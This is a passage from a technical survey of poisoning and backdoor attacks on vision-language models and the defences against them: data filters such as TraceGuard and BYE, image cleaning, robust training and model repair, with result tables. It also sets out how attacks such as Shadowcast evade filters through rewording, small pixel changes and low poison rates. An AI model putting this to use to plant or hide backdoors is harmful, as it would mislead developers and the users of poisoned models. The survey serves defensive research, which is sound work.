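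None of this work documents a deliberate attack on a visual instruction set. That is only weak reassurance, because a successful clean-label attack would leave the dataset looking normal and the model failing on one subject. Even obvious problems can escape notice at this scale, as they did in LAION-5B, which turned out to contain images of child sexual abuse.

### Reading the text and looking at the picture

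A reviewer can't detect a Shadowcast poison just by reading its text, because the text is true. The writing style doesn't help either, since language models wrote both the poisons' texts and much of the clean data.

Large multimodal datasets contain too many examples for anyone to read in full. At ten seconds per sample, one pass through FineVision would take about 67,500 hours, or roughly 34 years of full-time work. Developers therefore look at random samples, which usually miss rare poisons. If a set of 600,000 examples contains 300 poisons, a sample of 1,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one. With 50 poisons among 24 million examples, a sample of the same size has about a 0.2% chance, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poison.

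How often people would notice the altered pixels is uncertain. A test that Jang and colleagues used on training images with hidden logos could measure this. They asked people to act as a model's trainer and accept or reject each image based on its quality, its match with the text and any signs of manipulation. Reviewers had to explain each rejection, which helps separate those who noticed the tampering from those who disliked the picture.

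Wiedmann and colleagues also used language models and vision-language models to rate every question and answer in FineVision. The ratings cover formatting, whether the answer is relevant to the question, whether the question requires the image, and how well the question corresponds to the image, but not whether the answer is true. "Joe Biden" is a relevant, well-formatted answer to "Who is this person?" even if the photograph shows someone else. Even some dirty-label poisons could therefore get high ratings.

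### Scoring whether image and text match

Automatic filters can at least check every example. In *TraceGuard*, Li and colleagues compared their own method with three existing filters. CLIPScore filtering measures how similar CLIP's features for the image and text are, then discards the lowest-scoring pairs. VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser) uses a multimodal model to check whether the image and text agree. The filter from the birthday-cake study looks for examples with unusually few close neighbours in feature space.

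The table gives the share of poisons each filter removed, followed by the share of clean examples it removed by mistake:

| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Neighbour filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | 96.6% / 4.6% | 86.2% / 16.2% | 8.6% / 4.9% |
| BadSem | 13.2% / 4.7% | 32.4% / 10.7% | 3.6% / 4.4% |
| TokenSwap | 6.3% / 3.9% | 18.9% / 15.8% | 5.1% / 7.1% |
| CBV | 7.6% / 4.9% | 8.0% / 10.6% | 12.8% / 4.9% |
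| MP-Nav | 0.0% / 5.1% | 0.0% / 23.4% | 10.0% / 2.7% |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 50.0% / 5.0% |

On Shadowcast, VDC removed 14% of the poisons and 23% of the clean data, so it did no better than a filter that discarded examples at random. This makes sense, because an altered photograph of Biden paired with a text about Biden has no mismatch for a model to detect. VDC may have removed so much clean data because the dataset's long descriptions contain many details that a model could flag as wrong.

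CLIPScore probably worked well on VL-Trojan because the attacker's text doesn't match the image's features. The text doesn't describe the picture, and the attack's patch groups the features of patched images together, apart from those of clean images.

CLIPScore's failure to catch any Shadowcast poisons is more surprising, since this attack also gives an image the features of something its text doesn't describe. The poisons' scores shifted in the suspicious direction by about half the spread of the middle 50% of clean scores. But clean scores vary so much that a cutoff that flagged 5% of clean examples would have caught only 2% of the poisons. The filter may have missed them because its encoder differed from the one the attacker had targeted, and so still recognised most of the visible picture. A developer could try scoring the data with the same encoder that the finished model will use,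 which should reveal a larger mismatch.

Removing some of the poisons may not weaken the attack. The neighbour filter caught half of the Shadowcast poisons, yet the attack's success rate rose by 0.5 points from about 97%. CLIPScore and VDC each lowered the rate by only 0.17 points. The 97% rate is also evidence of how well Shadowcast works, because it comes from an independent run on the same 3,500 clean examples that Xu and colleagues used.

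The CBV results are harder to interpret because the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time in these tests without any filter, far below the 84% to 88% that Guo and colleagues reported. The filters missed most of CBV's poisons, but these results can't show whether filtering would stop a working version of the attack.

Li and colleagues argue that these filters share a basic weakness because they score each example separately. A poisoning attack works because many examples push the model toward the same answer, and normal individual scores don't limit their combined effect. An attacker can therefore make every example look ordinary without weakening the attack.

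### Removing duplicates and running benchmarks

To find duplicates, Wiedmann and colleagues compared images using features designed to detect copies, with a similarity threshold of 0.95. This would catch an attacker who repeated one picture many times, and might have caught the birthday cake. Shadowcast starts each poison from a different photograph, so its poisons are no more alike than other pictures of the same person. The check could flag an altered photograph as a near-copy if the dataset also contained the original. But FineVision's process uses such matches mainly to merge overlapping datasets, and a developer who kept only one of the two images might keep the poisoned one.

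Developers can test the finished model on benchmarks, but an average score can hide a complete failure on one subject. Models poisoned with Shadowcast, for example, still scored normally on VizWiz and GQA. If five of a benchmark's 10,000 questions show an engine light and poisoning makes the model get all five wrong, its score falls by at most 0.05 percentage points. Retraining the model with the examples in a different random order could easily change the score by more. A developer could test subjects one at a time, but wouldn't know which of thousands to choose.

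### How many flagged examples are poisons

Even a very good filter produces mostly false alarms when poisons are rare. Let π be the poison rate, r the poison recall (the share of poisons the filter flags), and f the false-positive rate. The share of flagged examples that are poisons is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a dataset of 600,000 examples, about the size of LLaVA-1.5's, contains 300 poisons. A filter with perfect recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags all 300, along with 29,985 clean examples, so only about 1 in 100 flagged examples is a poison. Checking them at one minute each would take about 500 hours, and reviewers might still miss a clean-label poison. For half of the flagged examples to be poisons, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.05%.

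A detector with VDC's results on Shadowcast would do much worse. It would flag 42 of the 300 poisons and about 140,000 clean examples, so roughly one in 3,300 flagged examples would be a poison. The other 258 poisons would stay in the dataset.

Filters look more practical in small experiments than they would be on real datasets. With 50 poisons among 3,500 clean examples, the same perfect-recall filter would flag all 50 poisons and 175 clean examples. Poisons would make up 22% of the flagged examples, and a person could check all 225 in an afternoon.

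A developer could skip the review and discard everything the filter flags. Losing 5% of the clean data might be acceptable if the loss were random, but filters tend to flag unusual examples. Li and colleagues note that harmless rare examples can get extreme scores, and Wiedmann and colleagues found that keeping a broad dataset gave better results than filtering it aggressively. Discarding rare examples could also help an attacker. If a filter removed most of the clean pictures of engine lights but missed some of the poisons, fewer correct examples would be left to counteract those poisons.

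## Filtering poisoned examples out of the training set

CLIPScore and VDC score each image–text pair separately, so they miss poisons that look normal on their own. Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, instead looks for unusual relations between examples across the whole dataset. Another filter, BYE, trains a model on the suspect data and measures where the model attends. Both filters work very well on some attacks and fail on others.

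### Comparing an example with its neighbours

Poisoned examples have to reinforce one another to change a model, so they must share something, such as a phrase, a trigger or a link between one person's face and another's name. TraceGuard looks for signs of this shared feature.

Consider one Shadowcast pair, an altered photograph of Joe Biden with a truthful text about him. If the filter's encoder reacts to the altered pixels as the attacker intended, the images with the most similar features show Donald Trump, while the most similar texts name Biden. An ordinary photograph of Biden has neighbours that show and name the same person. TraceGuard measures this with neighbour support:

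$$S_{x \to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_x(i)} \langle e_y(y_i), \, e_y(y_j) \rangle$$

N_x(i) is the set of the k = 10 images closest to image i. The text features e_y have length 1, so each inner product is the cosine similarity between two texts. Suppose texts about the same person have a similarity of 0.9 and texts about different people 0.5. If the altered photograph's ten neighbours are all real photographs of Trump, its support is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary photograph of Biden.

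In practice, the altered photographs are also close to one another, and their texts all name Biden. If six of the ten neighbours are poisons, support rises to 0.74. This may be why neighbour support detected few Shadowcast poisons.

Neighbour disagreement worked much better. It takes two steps through the dataset, one to similar images and one to similar texts, in both orders. Starting from the altered photograph, taking the image step first tends to lead to examples about Trump, while taking the text step first tends to lead to examples about Biden.

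The table describes all six measurements. For each one, Li and colleagues set a cutoff that flagged 5% of clean examples. The last three columns give the share of poisoned examples that the cutoff flagged. Text-Guided Backdoor is an attack on image search that uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger.

| Measurement | Sign of a poison | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | Text-Guided Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
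| Image-to-text support | Similar images have different texts | 17% | 35% | 0% |
| Text-to-image support | Similar texts have different images | 6% | 80% | 6% |
| Neighbour disagreement | The two orders lead to different examples | 90% | 75% | 9% |
| Support gap | Neighbours are much closer in one medium than in the other | 70% | 0% | 2% |
| Phrase frequency | The text contains a phrase that many others share | 2% | 0% | 100% |
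| Erasure gain | Deleting one phrase makes the text fit its image neighbours better | 72% | 55% | 5% |

Li and colleagues also weakened five attacks without changing the number of poisons. The poisons became harder to tell from clean data as the attacks lost strength, which supports the idea that these measurements detect what makes an attack work.

### Deciding what to remove

The measurements have different scales, so TraceGuard uses each one to rank all examples from least to most suspicious. It then builds five final rankings from these. The first merges the two support measurements, and the second uses neighbour disagreement alone. The third takes the higher of each example's ranks on erasure gain and phrase frequency, and the fourth does the same with erasure gain and the support gap. The fifth takes each example's highest rank on any measurement.

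Averaging the six ranks would hide an example that stands out on only one of them. In a test on five attacks, averaging left the attacks' success rates at 24% to 100%, while the full method left them at no more than 3.2% after removing the same number of examples.

TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings place each example in their top 10%. As its main ranking, it chooses one whose leading examples also rank highly in the others. It considers removing the top share p of this ranking, for eleven values of p between 1% and 70%. With c for the average count inside that share minus the average count outside it, TraceGuard picks the p that maximises

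$$p\,(c - 2)$$

as long as c is at least 1. Suppose that c is 4.0 for the top 5%, 3.2 for the top 10% and 2.3 for the top 20%. The scores are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06, so TraceGuard would select the top 10%.

Before removing any examples, TraceGuard looks for alternatives to this selection. If a phrase is common among the selected examples but rare in the rest of the dataset, the examples containing it form an alternative group. If there is no such phrase, TraceGuard looks for a small group at the top of a ranking whose measurements are far more extreme than those of the examples just below. It removes the alternative group with the largest c, or the original selection if no alternative qualifies. On MP-Nav, these last steps raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and reduced the share of clean examples removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

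### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested filters against 19 attack configurations. Nine of these poison the fine-tuning of vision-language models, and most of the others target CLIP-style models. On average, the filter TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples, and it removed at least 90% of the poisons in every configuration. VDC had the next highest average, removing 46.9% of the poisons, along with 23.0% of the clean examples.

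Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. Shadowcast's rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2% and MP-Nav's from 94.3% to 0.7%. For BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP-style models, filtering with TraceGuard left a success rate of 4.2%, while removing the same number of examples at random left 88.8%.

Filtering also lowered performance on clean tasks, by 18.8 percentage points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. In a control experiment with Shadowcast, removing only the poisons lowered the clean score from 90.2% to 69.5%, so the loss of clean examples doesn't explain the drop. Because the poisons' texts are true, the poisons may also have taught the model answers that count as correct on the clean test.

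### When high recall is not enough

TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisons from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on CLIP-style models that uses poisoned texts. The few it missed were enough to sustain the attack, whose success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate experiment, removing only the detected poisons left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all the poisons lowered it to 1.6%.

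TokenSwap's success rate was still 39.2% after TraceGuard removed 92.1% of its poisons. Poisons had made up half of that training set, so they accounted for about 8% of the examples that remained. In two other experiments by the same team, the remaining success rates were only about 4% and 6%, so the outcome can vary considerably between training runs.

### Poison rates, clean data and encoders

When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate for BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed every poison at all four tested rates below 5%, while discarding 10% of each dataset. At a rate of 20%, it caught them all and reduced the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%. Low poison rates can't fully explain the misses, because TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ poison in the main comparison, where poisons made up only about 0.3% of the data, judging from the published figures. A different sample of examples may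 be enough to make detection fail.

Detection can also get worse as the poison rate rises. For the attack triggered by an ordinary concept, the filter detected all the poisoned examples at a poison rate of 10% but only 3.4% of them at 20%. At the higher rate, the attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time after filtering.

TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of each of three unpoisoned datasets and 20% of an unpoisoned mixture of four sources. From the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the CC3M examples but 5.7% of those from the COCO validation set. This unevenness matters because developers usually mix many sources. Even when c is below 1 for every share, TraceGuard starts with the top 1%, so it has no clear way to identify a clean dataset, and a developer can't treat the removed examples as evidence of an attack.

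TraceGuard removes only one group of examples, so it can miss poisoned examples when a dataset contains a mixture of attacks. When a dataset contained equal amounts of poison from four attacks, it found at least 90% of the poisoned examples from three of them but less than 1% of those from BadCLIP++. With only two attacks, it found all the BadCLIP++ examples but missed 95% of those from the other attack.

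The results also depend on which encoder the filter uses. The main tests used CLIP ViT-B/32. The table shows what happened with Shadowcast when Li and colleagues replaced it:

| Encoder | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (main tests) | 100% | 7.4% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 5.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.9% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.4% |

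The identical results for the main encoder and SigLIP suggest that both runs removed the same examples, probably because those examples shared uncommon phrases. If so, TraceGuard may have detected Shadowcast by its repeated wording as much as by its altered images, and more varied texts might evade it. Li and colleagues tested rewording on three other attacks.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

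Rewording didn't help two of those attacks. TraceGuard still caught every BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav poison with two, four or eight alternative wordings. Rewording was more effective for Text-Guided Backdoor, where two alternatives reduced TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

Li and colleagues also altered the poisoned images so that their neighbours looked more normal to the filter, changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. Even without filtering, these changes cut the attack success rate from 87.4% to 8.8% for BadCLIP++ and from 94.3% to 3.9% for MP-Nav. However, the search for these changes ran for only 40 steps with two restarts, so an attacker with more time might find images that evade the filter and still work.

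### Measuring where the model looks

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BYE ("Believe Your Eyes") in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*. It relies on an effect they call attention collapse, in which most of the model's attention to an image goes to the patch trigger rather than the rest of the scene.

The developer first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, including any poisons. The model then processes every training example again. As it produces the first token of each answer, BYE records how much attention each layer gives to each part of the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the image has 576 parts, and the spread of attention is

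$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{576} a_t \log a_t$$

where a_t is the share of attention on part t. This quantity, called entropy, is about 6.4 if the model attends equally to the whole image and about 1.4 if it attends equally to just four parts.

BYE keeps the layers in which the examples form two clearly separate groups and averages each example's entropy over those layers. It then sorts the examples into two clusters and removes the one with lower entropy. The developer fine-tunes the model again on the remaining examples.

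In the standard test, the trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, with sides one-sixteenth as long as the image's shorter side. Poisons made up 10% of the training data and all had the same fixed phrase as their answer. Rong and colleagues tested four datasets, covering science questions, diagrams, everyday photographs and satellite images:

| Model | Poisons removed | Removed examples that were poisons | Attack success before | Attack success after |
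|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.3–99.4% | 95.8–99.9% | 82.8–99.9% | 0.0–1.4% |
| InternVL2.5 | 82.0–99.8% | 92.4–99.1% | 76.6–99.8% | 6.9–12.4% |

These figures imply that BYE discarded less than 1% of the clean data, much less than TraceGuard's average. When an attacker spread several patches over each image, BYE still found 88.6% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate to 1.2%.

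### When no patch draws attention

A pattern blended over the whole picture doesn't draw the model's focus to one small area. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) tested BYE on such patterns, again with a 10% poisoning rate. On InternVL2.5, BYE found 96.1% of the poisoned examples with a patch but none of those with a blended pattern. For three other triggers that affect the whole image, such as slight warping, it found between 4.7% and 11.7%.

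BYE also worked poorly against patches on newer models. On LLaVA-NeXT it found only 7.4% of the patched examples. On Qwen3-VL it found 99.9%, but the reported precision implies that it also discarded about 65% of the clean examples. Attention in these models apparently doesn't collapse onto a patch as reliably as it does in LLaVA-1.5.

Filtering can make the attack worse. Blended trigger patterns sometimes raised entropy, so BYE kept the poisoned examples and discarded clean ones. When this happened with LLaVA-NeXT on two datasets, the retrained model answered every ordinary question incorrectly and gave the attacker's phrase for every image with the trigger.

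BYE would probably miss Shadowcast too. A model that learns to call Trump "Biden" has no trigger patch to draw its attention, so it can attend to his face as it would in any portrait. Neither study tested an attack without a trigger.

TCAP, the filter that Liu, Fang and Cong propose, measures how a model divides its attention between the system instructions, the image and the user's question. Backdoor triggers changed this division in a few attention heads, the units that compute attention within each layer. On the science questions, TCAP found between 70.2% and 100% of the poisons across three models and five image triggers. It also found every poison when the trigger was the word "Hello!" at the start of the question. The lowest poison rate tested was 5%, and all the poisons had the same answer, which may make the change in attention easier to detect.

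### Older clustering and spectral filters

A related family of filters, developed for image classifiers, trains a classifier on the suspect data and examines the features it gives to the images in each class. Activation Clustering looks for two separate groups within a class. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and flags the images that lie farthest along it. These methods work because a classifier often learns a trigger as a strong, separate signal, which moves poisoned images away from clean images with the same label. But *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers can avoid this separation by changing only the data. They add the trigger to some images without changing their labels, so the classifier also has to use the rest of the picture. They also put weaker, varied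 versions of the trigger in the training data and save the full version for the attack. These filters are also harder to apply to instruction data, because free-text answers don't divide neatly into classes.

### Assumptions and running costs

A filter can't identify poisons without assuming something about the attack or the clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with hats pasted onto training photographs of cats. The labels stay correct, but the classifier learns to connect hats with cats, so adding a hat to another photograph pushes the classifier's answer toward "cat". A tennis ball has a similar effect in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, although nobody poisoned the data. A filter that looks only for such patterns can't tell an attacker's hats from harmless tennis balls, which helps explain why TraceGuard removes clean data.

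Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that each additional example containing it changes the model the most. Measuring this directly takes a lot of compute. They trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of a set of tiny images to study one trigger, but their practical filter uses an approximation that needs less compute.

The other filters make different assumptions:

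| Filter | Assumption about the poisons | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | They share phrases or have unusual neighbours under the chosen encoder | Encoding and comparing all examples, with no training of the final model |
| BYE | The trigger concentrates attention on a small area | An extra fine-tuning run and a pass through the data |
| TCAP | The trigger changes how attention is divided between instructions, image and question | An extra fine-tuning run and a pass through the data |
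| Clustering and spectral filters | They form a separate group in the trained model's features | An extra training run and an analysis of each class |

LLaVA-1.5 takes about a day to train, and BYE or TCAP would roughly double that time. TraceGuard's measured steps took three to four hours on the largest test dataset, which had about 592,000 examples. If its running time keeps growing at the measured rates, 24 million examples would take about four days.

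## Cleaning images, hardening training and repairing poisoned models

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples may still be able to make them harmless. The developer can process every training image to destroy small pixel changes, change the training procedure so that the model doesn't learn the attacker's association, or repair the model afterwards. Several recent methods almost eliminate backdoors with visual triggers, but there is very little evidence on defending against attacks like Shadowcast, which have no trigger.

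### Compressing, cropping and reconstructing images

A poisoned image relies on many small pixel changes that work together, so an edit that disturbs them might stop the poison from working while leaving the picture recognisable. JPEG compression is one such edit. It splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, represents each block as a sum of waves, and rounds each wave's strength to a multiple of some step. If the step is 20 and the attacker raises a wave's strength from 31 to 34, both values round to 40 and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a strength from 29 to 32, the rounded value goes from 20 to 40, so compression can also magnify a change.

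Random cropping and resizing shift the attacker's pattern relative to the grid of patches the vision encoder processes, so a pattern computed for one alignment may not work for another.

Xu and colleagues tested whether two edits to the training images would protect LLaVA-1.5 from Shadowcast. The attack remained effective on all four tasks after random cropping and resizing, and on three of the four after compression. The researchers plot the success rates without stating them, so it's hard to tell how much protection each edit gave.

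An attacker who expects these edits can prepare for them. Poisons made with the same random cropping did better than those made without it. JPEG compression rounds values, and a gradient-based search can't work through that step function, so the attacker needs a smooth approximation of it. Including this approximation raised the success rate in most cases. Gradient matching attacks on classifiers also became effective again once Geiping and colleagues accounted for random edits.

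Diffusion purification cleans images more thoroughly, by adding noise and then removing it. Li and colleagues describe DataElixir, a 2024 method that reconstructs poisoned images with diffusion and gives them new labels. New labels would help against dirty-label poisons, but Shadowcast's texts already describe their images correctly, so any benefit would have to come from changing the image. If reconstruction restored the normal features of an altered photograph of Biden, the photograph and its text would become a harmless training example. But diffusion may not remove every alteration, since it only partly undid the protection on Miao and colleagues' photographs.

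All these edits can also damage clean examples. JPEG usually rounds fine detail most heavily, so compression strong enough to erase a hidden pattern may also blur small print, such as the dose on a medicine bottle. A diffusion model may replace unclear letters with plausible but wrong ones. Cropping can remove something the text describes, such as a dashboard light, so that the image and text no longer match. A developer training a model to read documents would probably notice these losses sooner than one training a model to name animals.

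### Training that makes triggers harder to learn

In *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) present RobustIT, a training method for models with a frozen vision encoder and a mostly frozen language model. It changes the training of the remaining parts in two ways. First, it compares each example with a slightly altered copy. The copy's image has different colours or is a mirror image, and its text has some words missing or replaced by synonyms. The method adds this term to the training loss:

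$$\alpha\Big(\|H(x) - H(A_v(x))\|^2 + \|E(t) - E(A_t(t))\|^2\Big)$$

H gives the connecting layers' features for image x, E gives the embeddings of text t, A_v and A_t are the random alterations, and α is the term's weight. Mirroring moves a patch from one corner to another, so features that depend on the patch's exact position increase this loss.

Second, the method switches off the channels (individual features) that respond most strongly in the connecting layers, because Xun and colleagues had found abnormally strong responses in backdoored models. It keeps a running average of each channel's response and, in the best setting, switches off the half with the strongest average responses.

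RobustIT reduced the success rates of seven trigger attacks on Otter, a model related to OpenFlamingo, with 1% of the data poisoned. On Flickr30k photographs, the attacks succeeded between 13.9% and 99.0% of the time after ordinary training, and at most 3.4% of the time after RobustIT. On COCO, the rates fell from 15.6–99.1% to at most 1.1%. Training took about 14% longer with RobustIT. Captions improved even when the data contained no poison, with the CIDEr score on Flickr30k rising from 36.1 to 54.1.

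However, captioning scores may miss some of the side effects. Mirroring an image reverses any text and swaps left and right. A model that learns to ignore these changes could get worse at reading signs or describing where things are, and short captions would rarely show it.

Xun and colleagues didn't test poisons without triggers, and the comparison between copies could conceivably help such an attack. If mirroring an altered photograph of Biden breaks the feature collision, the unmirrored copy has Trump's features and the mirrored copy has Biden's. The added loss would then train the connecting layers to produce similar features for both copies, which is close to what the attacker wants.

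A later method also trains on two versions of each image. In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover, scramble or add noise to a random area that makes up 1% to 5% of the picture. They argue that a backdoored model repeats the attacker's answer almost identically for both versions, while the predictions behind a normal answer vary a little. Their training loss is

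$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{patch} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{cv} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{ent}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second keeps the model's internal features similar for the two versions, the third penalises word probabilities that are too similar, and the fourth penalises overconfident predictions. The λ values are weights.

This method was much less effective than RobustIT, though it was tested at a 5% poisoning rate instead of 1%. Six trigger attacks on OpenFlamingo each succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on COCO without the defence and between 27.1% and 58.6% of the time with it. The defended rates on Otter and BLIP-2 ranged from 30.6% to 60.4%, and many of these defended rates, across all three models, would probably still satisfy an attacker.

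The defence also lowered OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score from 98.9 to 89.4 when there was no attack. The third term may partly explain this drop. Covering a small piece of sky shouldn't change the answer to a question about a car's colour, but the loss falls if the word probabilities change. Under the patch attack, the defence raised the score only from 1.5 to 45.5, less than half the normal level, although Fang and colleagues report that their method restores normal captioning after an attack.

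### Rewriting the training answers

Some newer models write text by diffusion, filling in a row of blanks over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Because these models learn from partly blank text, they can also handle blanks among the image vectors. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) use this ability to have the backdoored model itself rewrite poisoned training answers.

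The developer first trains the model on the suspect data. For each training image, the developer then estimates how much the model's first predictions would change if image vector i were blank:

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta e_i^{\top} J_i^{\top} F J_i \, \Delta e_i$$

Δe_i is the difference between the vector and a blank. J_i describes how the vector affects the model's scores for possible words, and F describes how changes in those scores affect the word probabilities. The developer blanks out the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of vectors, depending on the model, and has the model write a new answer. If these vectors include the trigger, the new answer should be normal. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the complete images with the new answers, so it learns to respond normally when the trigger is present.

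The tests used a small black patch as the trigger and trained only the connector. Poisons made up 20% of the data, or 40% for the last attack on the LaViDa model. The table gives success rates for LLaDA-V first and LaViDa second:

| Attack | Backdoored model | After training on only the clean examples | After self-purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 98.5% / 93.5% | 95.0% / 59.5% | 1.0% / 1.5% |
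| Insert a phrase | 92.5% / 93.5% | 74.5% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Describe a dog as a boat | 94.5% / 90.0% | 78.5% / 26.0% | 0.5% / 1.0% |

Scores on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, stayed within two points of the backdoored model's. The choice of vectors was essential, because blanking out random ones left success rates of at least 88%.

The middle column assumes that a filter finds every poison, and is meant to show the best that filtering could do. The researchers presumably continued training the backdoored model, because a model trained from its original weights on only clean examples would have no backdoor to remove. A developer with a perfect filter could start again from the original weights, so the column probably understates what filtering could achieve.

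Self-purification could be risky against Shadowcast. A poisoned model already misidentifies Trump as Biden in ordinary photographs, and there is no trigger to blank out, so the model might write the false name into correct answers.

### Restoring parts of the connector

Someone who downloads a finished model may not have its training data at all. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair such a model using 256 clean examples and the connector's weights from before fine-tuning. They found that small changes to a backdoored connector's weights raised the loss on clean examples more than the same-sized changes to a clean connector's. Their method, Perturb-Select-Restore, looks for the channels most responsible for this sensitivity. It temporarily multiplies each channel's output u by two factors:

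$$\tilde u = \theta \,(1 + \delta)\, u$$

θ starts at 1 and can fall as low as 0, while δ stays between -0.016 and 0.016. In each of 1,000 rounds, the method searches for the values of δ that raise the loss most, then adjusts θ to lower it. A small penalty also pushes θ toward zero. Channels that are very sensitive to δ tend to get a low θ. The method then discards both factors and restores the channels with the lowest θ to their weights from before fine-tuning. The recommended setting restores 30% of the channels in each layer.

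The researchers tested six trigger attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in captioning and question answering. Success rates fell from between 90.6% and 99.9% to at most 1.7%. The table gives some of the captioning results, with LLaVA-1.5 first and Qwen3-VL second:

| Attack | No defence | Further training on clean data | Restoring random channels | Perturb-Select-Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.4% / 99.3% | 99.4% / 99.3% | 0.7% / 53.5% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
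| Blended pattern | 95.4% / 91.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.8% / 16.4% | 1.5% / 1.7% |
| Slight warping | 92.4% / 95.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 16.9% / 47.6% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
| TrojVLM | 93.5% / 97.4% | 93.5% / 97.3% | 3.4% / 67.8% | 1.6% / 0.3% |

Restoring random channels worked surprisingly well on LLaVA-1.5, so restoration itself accounts for much of the benefit on that model. Choosing the channels carefully matters more for Qwen3-VL, whose connector has several parts.

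CIDEr scores on ordinary images started between about 120 and 130 and fell by less than five points. Restoring all of Qwen3-VL's connector would also have removed the backdoor, but the model would have lost what it learned in fine-tuning, and its score would have dropped to 68.8. But on one question-answering test, the repair lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 41.6%, which was already low after the VLOOD attack, to 26.6%.

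### Removing hijacked directions

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) remove part of the change made by fine-tuning instead of restoring whole channels. For each weight matrix, they compute ΔW, the difference between the suspect and pretrained weights, and find its ten strongest directions. They then fine-tune the pretrained model for eight steps on 64 clean examples and find the ten strongest directions of the resulting change.

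The two sets should be similar if both runs mainly taught the same task. When the researchers compared backdoored and clean versions of LLaVA-1.5, most directions were within 30 degrees of each other, but one was more than 70 degrees away from those in the clean version. They call this a hijacked direction. The method removes every direction that differs by more than 50 degrees:

$$W_{repaired} = W_{suspect} - \Delta W \, D D^{\top}$$

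The columns of D are the directions to remove. For example, if a row of ΔW is (3, 4) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), removing that direction leaves (3, 0). The remaining 3 is presumably needed for the ordinary task.

This lowered the success rate of all six trigger attacks from between 81.6% and 100% to 0% on both models and both tasks. Clean performance usually changed little or improved, though LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score after the VLOOD attack fell from 70.2 to 61.4. The method also worked when the attacker had trained the whole model. When the backdoor was only in the vision encoder, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%.

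Ordinary further training on clean data is a much less predictable way to repair a model. Liu and colleagues found that it completely removed the blended-pattern backdoor from LLaVA-1.5's captioning, but in Yang and colleagues' tests the same kind of attack still succeeded 93.2% of the time afterwards.

Both teams also tested attackers who knew about the repair and controlled training. The strongest attack against Perturb-Select-Restore simulated the repair during training, but its success rate after the real repair was at most 2.9%. To evade the removal of hijacked directions, the attacker penalised changes outside the directions of a clean run. The defender lowered the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees, and the repair still removed every working backdoor. Stronger penalties stopped the backdoor from forming.

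### Cleaning each query

A company can also leave the model unchanged and clean each image that users submit, as ZIP (zero-shot image purification) has done since 2023. Other methods change how the model processes each query internally. Yang and colleagues compared their repair with two of these, PurMM and CleanSight. Both stopped a patch backdoor completely, but the TrojVLM attack still succeeded 50.0% of the time with PurMM and 11.7% with CleanSight. These methods also add computation to every query, so the one-time repair took less computation overall after 16 queries compared with PurMM and after 68 compared with CleanSight.

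Cleaning queries wouldn't stop an attack without a trigger, because the user's photograph contains nothing to remove.

### Trusted copies and poisons without triggers

The main defences have different requirements:

| Defence | Trusted earlier copy of the model | Clean data | Tested on poisons without triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and JPEG compression | No | None | Yes, on Shadowcast |
| RobustIT | Only the parts that stay frozen | None | No |
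| Cross-view training | No | None | No |
| Self-purification | No | None | No |
| Perturb-Select-Restore | Yes | 256 examples | No |
| Removal of hijacked directions | Yes | 64 examples | No |

The two repair methods need a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. A developer who did the fine-tuning will usually have one, but someone who downloads the model can use these methods only if its publisher also released that copy. The copy must be clean too, because the methods keep or restore its weights. If an attacker poisoned an earlier stage of training, the repair could leave that poison in place.

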